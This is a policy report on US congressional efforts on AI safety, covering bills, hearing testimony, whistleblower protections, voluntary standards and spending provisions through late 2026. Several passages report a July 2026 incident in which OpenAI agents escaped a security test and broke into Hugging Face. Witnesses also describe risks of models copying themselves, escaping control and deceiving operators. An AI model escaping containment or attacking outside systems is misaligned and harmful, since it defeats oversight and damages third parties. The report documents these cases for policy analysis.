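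Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, was a powerful sponsor because she chaired the Commerce Committee. In April 2024, she and Young introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, which would have written the AI Safety Institute into law. The Biden administration had set up the institute inside NIST in 2023 without a statute, so a later administration could change or close it. The bill would also have given the institute a mandate to develop voluntary standards, and funded shared facilities for testing AI and prize competitions for researchers. It placed no binding safety duties on developers and set no penalties for unsafe models.

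Because the bill required nothing of companies, finding cosponsors was much easier. Its nine sponsors came from both parties and included three of the four senators behind the roadmap, Schumer and Rounds among them. The committee approved it about three months after introduction and formally reported it in December, on the same day as the Thune-Klobuchar bill. Like that bill, it expired without a floor vote.

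Safety groups could still help with a bill this mild, and one of the easiest ways was to spot drafting errors. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) compares the revised Senate text with a similar House bill, clause by clause. The Senate version required "the Director" to establish the institute without saying which director. It presumably meant the head of NIST, but another part of the bill defined "Director" as the head of the National Science Foundation. The House version avoided this problem by naming the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs NIST, and an aide could correct the Senate text in a minute.

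Cantwell and Young revived the bill in February 2026 (Axios, *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*, 2026). By then the Trump administration had renamed the institute CAISI and shifted its focus from safety to speeding up the industry's growth. A statute passed in 2024 would have made that change harder but not impossible, since an administration can still underfund or neglect an office it dislikes.

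### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Covers | Regulator | Main duties | Penalties | Safety groups and researchers | Last recorded action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework | Models like GPT-4; high-risk uses | New independent body | License, testing, incident reports | Amounts not set | Russell and Bengio testified to the sponsors' subcommittee | Published September 8, 2023 |
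| Romney framework | Models above 10^26 operations that are general-purpose or built for weapons-related fields | Four options | Notice before training, license before release | Not set | MIRI asked for wider scope | Became a bill in December 2024 |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Nearly the same models | New office in Commerce | Developer-run test, possible 90-day review | Up to 10 years in prison; up to $1 million a day | Center for AI Policy and ARI backed it | Referred to Commerce Committee, December 19, 2024 |
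| Thune-Klobuchar bill | Listed uses, such as hiring and policing | Commerce | Reports, risk assessments, self-certification | Enforcement if not corrected in 15 days | IBM, not a safety group, endorsed it | On Senate calendar, December 18, 2024 |
| Cantwell-Young bill | AI research and voluntary standards | AI Safety Institute | None binding on developers | None | Future of Life Institute compared it with the House bill | On Senate calendar, December 18, 2024; revived February 2026 |

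Proposals got further the less they demanded of frontier developers. Five proposals are too few to prove that lighter demands were the reason, because the milder bills also had better-placed sponsors and more time.

### Did advocates waste 2023?

Green-Lowe complains that the safety movement had no concrete policy to offer in spring 2023 and so, in effect, wasted its best opportunity. The dates partly support him. Altman asked senators for licensing in May 2023, but the Center for AI Policy did not publish its first model bill until April 2024. In between, aides asked Akash for a bill he did not have, and Blumenthal missed his own deadline for producing one. Romney's group then needed eight months to turn a two-page framework into legal text. A good draft in September 2023 might have spared Blumenthal and Hawley much of the drafting.

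But the fate of the Commerce Committee bills makes it hard to believe that a draft would have produced a law. Thune and Klobuchar had IBM's support, and they had full text in November 2023, while interest was still high. Their bill took more than eight months to get a committee vote and never got a floor vote. Schumer, who controlled the floor, did not bring up the Cantwell-Young bill either, though he had put his name on it and it required almost nothing of anyone. A bill that made OpenAI apply for a license would have been harder to pass than either.

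Advocates who wanted the Romney bill to cover loss of control needed credible officials to testify to that risk more than they needed draft language. The bill left the risk out, although MIRI had made its request seven months before the bill appeared, when there was plenty of time to add a clause. The senators could cite the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the FBI on weapons and cyberattacks, but their letter cites no comparable official warning about AI escaping human control. The five senators wanted broad support and had little reason to go beyond what the government's own experts had told them.

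The movement probably lost time in 2023. A frontier bill introduced that summer would have had about 18 months for hearings, amendments and new cosponsors, while the Romney bill had 15 days. In those 18 months, somebody might have noticed that the frontier bill covered only models people could already use.

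## Testifying before Congress

Safety researchers who want the congressional record to include the risk of AI escaping human control have to testify about it, and they can testify only if a committee invites them.

### How a witness gets five minutes

The committee chair has the most say over who testifies. The Congressional Research Service (2026) suggests that Senate committees choose witnesses with committee leaders, executive branch officials and leaders on the issue. An advocacy group that knows the committee's staff can propose its own expert or somebody else's. Senate rules let the minority party call witnesses on at least one day if most of the minority members on the committee ask. Chairs usually avoid the extra day by letting the minority pick someone for the panel.

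Witnesses must file written testimony at least a day ahead, except before the Appropriations Committee, according to the Congressional Research Service. This testimony can run to dozens of pages and include evidence and proposed legal text. Spoken testimony normally lasts five minutes, or about 700 words. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) notes that aides often draft senators' questions. They may therefore read the written testimony more closely than anyone else.

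After the hearing, senators can send witnesses written questions, called questions for the record. Witnesses have time to answer these precisely, often with a lawyer's help. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023), the record of a hearing on September 12, 2023, devotes about 44 pages to the spoken part, and the prepared statements and written answers continue past page 115.

A hearing can put facts and promises on the record, and a witness who knowingly lies to Congress risks prosecution. But committees amend bills in markups, not hearings, and the committee that hears the witness may not be the one that handles the bill.

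### Licenses and recalls, 2023

On May 16, 2023, Blumenthal's Judiciary subcommittee heard testimony from Sam Altman, IBM's privacy chief Christina Montgomery, and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who doubts that current AI methods will go much further. Fortune (2023) reported that Blumenthal opened by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written.

Sen. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, got the most specific answers by asking each witness to say in plain English which rules to adopt. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration requires for medicines. Altman asked for an agency that could grant and revoke licenses for the most capable systems. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Montgomery preferred to regulate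 particular uses of AI and doubted that a new agency was necessary.

The questioning also drew out things the witnesses had not volunteered. Altman had once written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal quoted the line but guessed that Altman had jobs in mind, and Altman answered about jobs. Altman said that the technology could "go quite wrong" only after Marcus pointed out that he had not named his worst fear (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI* reproduces Altman's statement under oath that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to within six months. This was useful to know because the Future of Life Institute had called for a six-month pause two months earlier.

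The subcommittee invited more safety researchers to its next AI hearing, on July 25. *The Future is Here* (Crowell, 2023) counts it as the Judiciary Committee's fifth hearing on AI that year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified that within two or three years AI might be able to supply the missing steps for a large-scale biological attack. He asked Congress to secure the supply chain for AI chips, require testing and audits of new models, and fund research into how to test them. In May 2025, within the period he gave, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make biological weapons. That fits his forecast, although Anthropic was judging its own product.

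Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, asked for national and international regulation and for public research on countermeasures against AI that escapes control. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook, made the most concrete proposals: a right to know whether one is talking to a machine, a recall of systems that break the rules, and a kill switch that must be used if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself.

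### What former employees can add

On September 17, 2024, the same subcommittee held a hearing called "Insiders' Perspectives." *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) lists four witnesses: Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff; Margaret Mitchell, who had worked on AI at Google; and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta.

Saunders gave the clearest example of evidence that an academic could not have supplied. He said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's internal security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Toner said that many outsiders dismissed talk of human-level AI as marketing, while people inside the companies treated it as a serious goal.

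Toner asked for transparency rules, outside audits, research on measuring AI, more technical staff in government, clearer liability, and protection for employees who report dangers. Saunders also wanted a safe channel for employees and independent testing before and after release. Mitchell asked companies to document their training data and analyze how their systems behave. Harris told the senators that voluntary self-regulation was a myth, and he backed the licensing framework that Blumenthal and Hawley had published a year earlier.

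What former employees know about AI companies goes out of date. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, testified to the Senate in September 2026 that AI was writing almost all the code at companies like OpenAI. He may well be right, but he did not see it himself. Academics have less access to the companies, but they can discuss the science without obligations to a former employer.

Former employees may be bound by non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticizing the company, and by confidentiality clauses, which forbid disclosing particular facts, such as test results or the design of a model. Vox reported in May 2024 that departing OpenAI staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign the company's exit papers or criticized the company. Kokotajlo had refused to sign. OpenAI then released former employees from the non-disparagement terms, but they still weren't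 free to disclose trade secrets. A witness can therefore say that he lost confidence in a company's leaders but may hesitate to describe the internal result that caused him to lose it.

A private contract generally does not excuse a subpoenaed witness from answering Congress, so some witnesses ask for a subpoena. A witness who accepts an ordinary invitation has less legal protection, and an employee who has not yet resigned also risks being fired.

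### The China committee, June 2025

On June 25, 2025, the House select committee on competition with China heard testimony from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, and Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defense think tank. Clark said that transformative systems might arrive by the end of 2026. He asked for stronger controls on chip exports and more federal capacity to test models. Beall also wanted export controls and testing, and he urged the government to prepare for AI that people might not be able to control, including by talking to China.

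The committee's senior Democrat, Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, was receptive. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Mowshowitz quotes him saying he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require human-level AI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. Mowshowitz agreed with the aim but noted that nobody knows how to make a system meet either requirement. The committee could not have advanced such a bill, because it can investigate and recommend but cannot mark up legislation.

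### Hinton's briefing and the "Rogue AI" hearing, September 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step supervision, got out of a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned in a widely read post that AI could kill everyone. Bernie Sanders cited the post when he invited senators to a private briefing on September 16, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The speakers were Max Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Hinton won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI.

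HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that nobody testified under oath and that there is no transcript. The public knows only what participants told reporters afterward. Asked how long Congress had to act, Hinton said "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He called the breach a "little Chernobyl." To explain his urgency, he cited other researchers' shrinking forecasts for superintelligence and AI's growing role in designing better AI, but he gave reporters no calculation for the one-year figure.

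A private meeting lets members ask basic questions without embarrassing themselves on camera. Sanders invited both parties to one such meeting, but Kennedy was the only Republican who came, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026). Kennedy said that even a 1 percent chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species deserved serious attention, but he thought Congress was not ready to attempt a global solution.

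Two weeks later, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee chaired by Hawley held a public hearing on the breach. The witnesses included Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, which tests models for deception (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026). The panel also included Kokotajlo; Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor; and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026).

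Painter told senators that agents now do work that would take human experts days. They work so fast and in such volume that companies use AI to monitor other AI. He asked companies and the government to publish more about what frontier models can do, how well their safeguards work, and any incidents in which agents misbehave. Several senators supported the request, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). METR had examined the breach, which gave Painter evidence that a professor or a long-departed employee would not have had.

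Kokotajlo, who now runs a small forecasting nonprofit, warned in a five-minute statement that there is a 50 percent chance companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He presented the date as a personal guess. He expected the companies to run groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the thousand or so that attacked Hugging Face, which would mean at least a few hundred thousand agents.

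Hawley focused mostly on liability and said AI developers should pay for the damage their products cause, as other manufacturers do. Ohm said existing law might already offer some ways to hold developers responsible. Senators disagreed about whether slowing AI development would give China the lead, and the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Hawley's subcommittee answers to a full committee chaired by Rand Paul of Kentucky, who is skeptical of new AI rules.

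The New York City Council did better at getting companies to appear. On October 5, senior representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026). SpaceXAI did not appear despite a subpoena. Democrats in Congress will gain control of subpoenas on January 3, 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the technology investigations that members have promised.

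### From testimony to bill text

Several of these requests also appear in bills, but in most cases little connects the two beyond the subject.

| Request | Witnesses | Similar proposal | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| License powerful models | Altman, May 2023 | Blumenthal-Hawley framework, September 2023 | Both sponsors heard the request in person |
| Be able to shut systems down | Russell, July 2023 | AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Shared idea only; three years apart |
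| Protect employees who report dangers | Toner and Saunders, September 2024 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, May 2025 | Timing; lead sponsor sat on the Judiciary Committee |
| Prepare for human-level AI | Beall, June 2025 | Krishnamoorthi's planned AGI Safety Act | He was already working on it |
| Report incidents | Painter, September 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | None; the bill came first |

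The licensing framework has the strongest claim to having been shaped by testimony, but the senators also brought their own ideas. In May 2023, Hawley told the witnesses that industries tend to capture the agencies that regulate them, and he suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. The framework included both a licensing body and a right to sue. Three years later, Hawley made much the same argument about liability when he questioned Painter's panel.

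Sen. Chuck Grassley of Iowa, the whistleblower bill's lead sponsor, wrote to OpenAI about its employee agreements in August 2024, the month before Saunders testified. So he knew about the problem before the hearing, though the hearing may have helped him find cosponsors.

The breach explains the Kill Switch Act better than testimony does. Lieu and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would require companies to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, but it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so OpenAI could have argued that it had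 nothing to report. If the sponsors revise the bill, adopting Painter's request for wider disclosure could help close that gap.

The best-documented case is Rocco Casagrande's written statement to Schumer's closed forum. The Romney group's letter cites the statement. Its claim about weapons was specific and in writing, so an aide could easily reuse it.

### Who fills the witness table

Company witnesses dominated some AI hearings, as critics complain, but not others. At the five hearings described above, only four of the 18 witnesses worked for AI developers (Altman, Montgomery, Amodei and Clark). At two other hearings, six of the seven witnesses came from companies. On September 12, 2023, the Judiciary subcommittee heard executives from Microsoft and Nvidia and one law professor. On May 8, 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee heard only Altman and executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker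 AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. Across all seven hearings, ten of the 25 witnesses came from companies. This is a small sample, and the true share is probably higher, since five of the hearings were included because safety witnesses spoke at them.

It matters which committee holds a hearing. The Senate sent its main AI bills of 2023 and 2024 to the Commerce Committee, but none of the five hearings with prominent safety witnesses took place there. At the Commerce hearing in 2025, Ted Cruz asked Altman how harmful it would be to require government approval in advance, as Cruz said Europe does. Altman, who had asked for licensing two years earlier, answered that it would be "disastrous." Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, summed up the session as talk of America, innovation and beating China, and complained that the race seemed to be about market share. Legis1's *Senate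 Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) reported that a Commerce panel that year again presented AI mainly as a source of growth.

Chairs also use hearings to promote bills they have already planned. Cruz used the 2025 session to promise a "regulatory sandbox," IAPP reported. That September he introduced the bill, which would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules.

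Eric Michael Garcia, a journalist quoted in Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'*, complained in September 2026 that Congress had held "almost zero hearings" on AI's threats to security, privacy and jobs. That is hard to accept literally, since the Judiciary Committee had held five AI hearings by July 2023. His complaint is more defensible if he meant that the hearings had led to little.

It is hard to test whether testimony changes votes because Congress has rarely voted on safety rules for frontier models. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws six days after Clark and Beall testified, but they had spoken to a House committee. Some indirect evidence suggests that hearings reach few members. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, called Coxon's post "the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher," according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking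 Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Bengio and Russell had testified more than three years earlier, so if Silverman was even roughly right, most members had not noticed their testimony.

Kennedy questioned Marcus in 2023 and heard Hinton in 2026. Around the time of the briefing, he asked the Senate to pass his own kill switch bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul objected, which was enough to block it. SBS does not report what led Kennedy to the bill.

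## Backing narrower bills: whistleblowers, voluntary standards and annual spending laws

Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's kill switch bill because he thought it covered too much. He said an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy refused because he expected another study to add delay.

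Safety groups also back bills much narrower than Kennedy's. A member of Congress can vote to protect whistleblowers without believing that AI might kill everyone. A group that helps an office with one bill also has a reason to call about the next. In its last year, the Center for AI Policy kept promoting its full model bill but also drafted separate texts on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and planning for frontier models.

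Small bills may use up attention that larger ones need. If an aide has half an hour a year for AI, discussing DNA screening leaves less time for licensing. ControlAI avoids this problem by refusing to support policies that don't address extinction. A former Center for AI Policy employee replied that interest in AI can grow, and pointed out that Rep. Bill Foster went to other AI safety events after touring the center's demonstration day. This is weak evidence, because Foster is a physicist who may have been interested anyway. How much a small bill takes away from larger ones also depends on the advocacy group's role. A group can endorse a bill in an afternoon, but leading the campaign for one may take months.

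### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, so they did little for him and the 12 other current and former AI company employees who signed an open letter in June 2024. The risks they feared were not yet illegal.

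Congress has often protected whistleblowers one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists earlier laws for nuclear energy, the federal government and airlines. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Grassley introduced on May 15, 2025, would do the same for AI. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors at nearly any business, so both OpenAI and a hospital that uses AI would have to comply.

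The bill protects employees who report two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art system. William Saunders told senators about one at OpenAI. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger clause matters most to safety groups because it covers conduct that breaks no law. Employees need only reasonably believe that the problem exists.

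The word "specific" would probably exclude some warnings that safety groups care about. If an engineer reports that a model gave usable instructions for making a pathogen and that the company plans to release it without fixing the problem, that report should qualify. An engineer who reports only that the company is trying to build superintelligence would have more trouble identifying a specific danger.

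The bill protects reports to a supervisor, someone else at the company with authority to act, regulators, law enforcement, and any member or committee of Congress. It doesn't protect reports to journalists or the public, so it wouldn't have covered Jacob Coxon's post about Anthropic. It would have given Kokotajlo a safer way to tell Congress what he knew, but no new right to criticize OpenAI in public.

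An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department under the procedures of the airline whistleblower law, which allow 90 days to file. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill allows years to file that lawsuit, but someone who was fired and spent four months looking for a lawyer could miss the complaint deadline and lose the chance to sue.

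The airline law's rules on proof are more generous to employees. The employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway. This could decide many cases, because companies seldom admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

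Employees who win would get their jobs back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and legal fees. An engineer who earned $400,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months would receive $1.2 million in back pay. Many AI employees hold shares worth more than their salaries, but the bill doesn't mention shares. It does forbid discrimination in the terms of "post-employment," and a court might apply that ban to a threat to cancel shares a former employee had already earned.

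Under the bill, no contract can waive the rights it creates, and no arbitration clause can keep an employee from seeking relief under it. A company could still enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who went to a newspaper. It might also argue that an employee who copied internal files to show Congress had not committed a "lawful act," the only kind the bill protects. The sponsors could prevent that argument by stating in the bill that a protected report does not breach a confidentiality agreement.

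AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, thinks the bill does most of what such a law should do, but it has proposed five categories of amendments. One gap is that a person who tests frontier models for an outside laboratory is the laboratory's employee, so the AI developer could end the contract over an unwelcome report without being the tester's "employer." Another is that the bill protects reports of federal violations, but the binding safety rules for frontier models are mostly in state laws such as California's. To be protected, an employee who reported that a company had ignored its published safety plan would also have to show a specific danger.

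The bill has had broad support outside the committee that controls it. Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with three Democrats and two other Republicans. Sen. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, signed on later, according to BillTrack50. Obernolte leads the House version. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the Senate sent the bill to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee because it concerns employment. By June 2026, only one of that committee's 23 members had cosponsored it, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

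BillTrack50 shows no action after the referral. In late September 2026 Grassley asked for unanimous consent to pass the bill, and it was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked two AI safety bills brought up for unanimous consent that month, Kennedy's and another that was presumably Grassley's.

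The bill will expire on January 3, 2027, unless it passes first. Bernie Sanders, the senior member on the Democratic side of the labor committee, would be in line to chair the committee after that. He had not cosponsored the bill by June, but he has since become one of the Senate's most active members on AI risk. The 2026 House draft also has whistleblower clauses, so Congress could still take up the idea if the bill expires.

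### Voluntary tests and standards

Supporters of mandatory audits need someone to define a good audit. The VET AI Act would have NIST develop voluntary guidelines for outside assessors who examine AI systems. The TEST AI Act would have NIST and the Energy Department work together on testbeds, facilities where researchers can try out AI systems under controlled conditions. Neither has become law, though the Senate Commerce Committee approved both in July 2024, along with the Thune-Klobuchar and Cantwell-Young bills.

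Neither bill would require developers to undergo testing. The bills could still help safety groups, because a later Congress could turn an established voluntary standard into a requirement, as supporters of mandatory testing want. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already supported outside audits, and he thought that part of the debate could move quickly. But companies could help write a weak standard and then cite it as proof that Congress needn't do more.

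The July breach at Hugging Face led to a similar bill on AI agents. Reps. Josh Gottheimer (D-N.J.) and Mike Lawler (R-N.Y.) announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 9, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Under the bill, NIST would write guidelines on how organizations should find the agents running on their systems, verify who built them and monitor what they do. The guidelines might help a company in Hugging Face's position notice an attack sooner, but they would do less to stop a developer from running an unsafe test.

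Another bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would exempt companies from antitrust law when they voluntarily share information about AI security risks or jointly delay a dangerous model's release, according to Steptoe. They would have to give written notice first. In September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. The exemption might not have protected the companies, because it covers delays in deploying models, whereas Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development.

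CAISI has no authorization from Congress. The Cantwell-Young bill would provide one, as would the June 2026 House draft, which would authorize $100 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2029, according to FedScoop. But an authorization only permits spending, and the Appropriations committees decide how much money an office gets.

The appropriations committees have been much less generous. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a fiscal 2026 spending package that gave NIST $1.85 billion. It required NIST to spend at least $55 million on research into measuring AI but allowed "up to" $10 million for CAISI, so NIST could give CAISI less without disobeying Congress. Even the full $10 million would be about half of 1 percent of NIST's budget and a tenth of what the House draft would authorize. For a group that wants better testing soon, getting an appropriations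 aide to replace "up to" with "not less than" may achieve more than passing a bill to authorize the office.

### What an endorsement is worth

Groups that endorse a bill usually give its sponsor a sentence or two of praise to use in a press release. The Office of Senator Coons (2025), for example, quoted Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation on the need to protect AI workers from retaliation.

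Advocates can also aim an endorsement at the person holding up a bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter that 22 groups sent to Sen. Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chairs the labor committee. Cassidy was the right recipient because he could have scheduled a markup, but there is no record that he did.

The Center for AI Policy was the only endorser of the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, a DNA screening bill. Screening makes it harder for someone who gets a pathogen's design from an AI model to buy the material to build it. A former employee of the Center considered the bill arguably the second most important of 2024 on AI and biological risks, but it did not pass. A bill's sponsor is likely to remember a sole endorser, but other offices may take a single endorsement as a sign that few people care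 about the bill.

Some endorsements do little directly for safety. Kraus lists the CREATE AI Act, which would give more people access to computing power for AI, among the bills the Center supported. Supporting the bill may have helped relations with its sponsors, but it was an odd priority for a group that wanted to slow dangerous development.

The former employee cited research finding that bills with more endorsements tend to attract more cosponsors, and that bills with more cosponsors are more likely to pass. State-level studies also suggest that support from interest groups helps bills get out of committee. These patterns do not show how much endorsements help, because groups prefer to back bills that already have good prospects, and sponsors who work hard for a bill tend to collect both endorsements and cosponsors. The whistleblower bill has many more endorsers than the DNA bill had,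 but it has also stalled.

### Getting into the defense and spending bills

To get a provision into the NDAA, a group first finds a member willing to submit it to the Armed Services Committee, usually early in the year. The committee's staff may put it in the draft that the chair brings to markup. If they don't, a committee member can offer it as an amendment during markup, and any member can offer it later on the floor. House and Senate negotiators then write the final text. If the provision concerns another committee's subject, such as export controls, that committee's leaders will expect a say, and their objection can be enough to remove it.

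Spending bills also begin with requests from members. A group can ask for money, for a condition on how an agency spends it, or for an instruction in the report that accompanies the bill. Instructions in a report are easier to get because they normally aren't legally binding. Agencies tend to follow them anyway, since the same committee will set their budget the next year.

The Center for AI Policy submitted 15 proposals for the fiscal 2026 defense and spending bills. According to Legis1, it reported spending $74,165 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025 and $531,720 in total since 2024. The group closed before negotiators finished the NDAA in December, so it could not defend its proposals at the end of the negotiations.

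That NDAA did direct the Defense Department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, which will study how advanced AI may develop, including the possibility of human-level systems, and how the department should adopt and oversee it. It also requires the department to develop security requirements for the AI it buys. Neither provision restricts what a company may build for other customers. But the committee gives officials a formal reason to plan for human-level AI, and it could produce the kind of official warning about loss of control that the Romney group lacked in 2024.

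The GAIN AI Act would require chip companies to certify that American buyers have priority before they export advanced chips to countries such as China. The Senate included it in its version of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, but negotiators dropped it late in the process. Opponents of state AI laws have also tried to use the NDAA to preempt those laws.

The provisions under discussion for fiscal 2027 are again mostly about chips. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were circulating language from four bills in November 2026. The updated AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving China remote access to them. The Chip Security Act, which the Center for AI Policy had endorsed, would require a way to verify a chip's location before it is exported. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment, and the fourth bill is the BLADE Act. Speaker Mike Johnson and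 the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip restrictions to the final text.

Licensing records released in November showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped as of May. Safety groups had been asking for tighter chip controls for years, and their earlier work meant that bill text was ready when the records came out. Green-Lowe had hoped his own model bill would have the same advantage.

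### Where the bills stand

| Bill or provision | Main effect | Last recorded action |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Protects workers who report AI dangers | Unsuccessful request for unanimous consent, late September 2026 |
| VET AI Act | Voluntary guidelines for outside assessments | Senate committee approval, July 2024; not enacted |
| TEST AI Act | Government testbeds for AI | Senate committee approval, July 2024; not enacted |
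| Cantwell-Young bill | Gives CAISI a basis in law | Revived February 2026 |
| CAISI provisions in the House draft | Authorizes $100 million a year | Discussion draft, June 4, 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | NIST guidelines for AI agents | Announced September 9, 2026 |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Antitrust exemption for safety cooperation | Introduced by August 3, 2026 |
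| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act | Better screening of DNA orders | 2024 bill expired in January 2025 |
| Steering committee in the fiscal 2026 NDAA | Defense Department planning for advanced AI | Became law, December 2025 |
| Chip export bills for the fiscal 2027 NDAA | Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | Revised text in circulation, November 2026 |

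## Backing mandatory testing and liability: the Hawley bills of 2025

On September 29, 2025, two years after publishing their one-page licensing framework, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make an AI company hand a new model to the government before selling it, which none of the narrower bills would do. The same day, Sen. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a bill with Hawley that would let people sue AI companies for the harm their products cause.

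### What the evaluation bill requires

Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. It has no revenue test, so it would apply even to a startup with no sales. It would also apply to a company that substantially modifies someone else's covered model. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to enact a resolution approving it, which is about as hard as passing a new law.

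Within 90 days of enactment, the Energy Department would have to open a program to measure how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident." The term includes loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and deception of the system's own operators. It also includes serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition or labor markets. Loss of control is broad enough to include a chatbot answering in French when its operator asked for English. This breadth matters less than it might because the definition guides the government's testers and doesn't create a duty to report every such incident.

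Developers would have to participate in the program and hand over on request whatever it needs, including code, training data, model weights and details of how they built the system. Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting both duties. The fine for violating any of these rules would be at least $1 million a day.

### One developer under the bill

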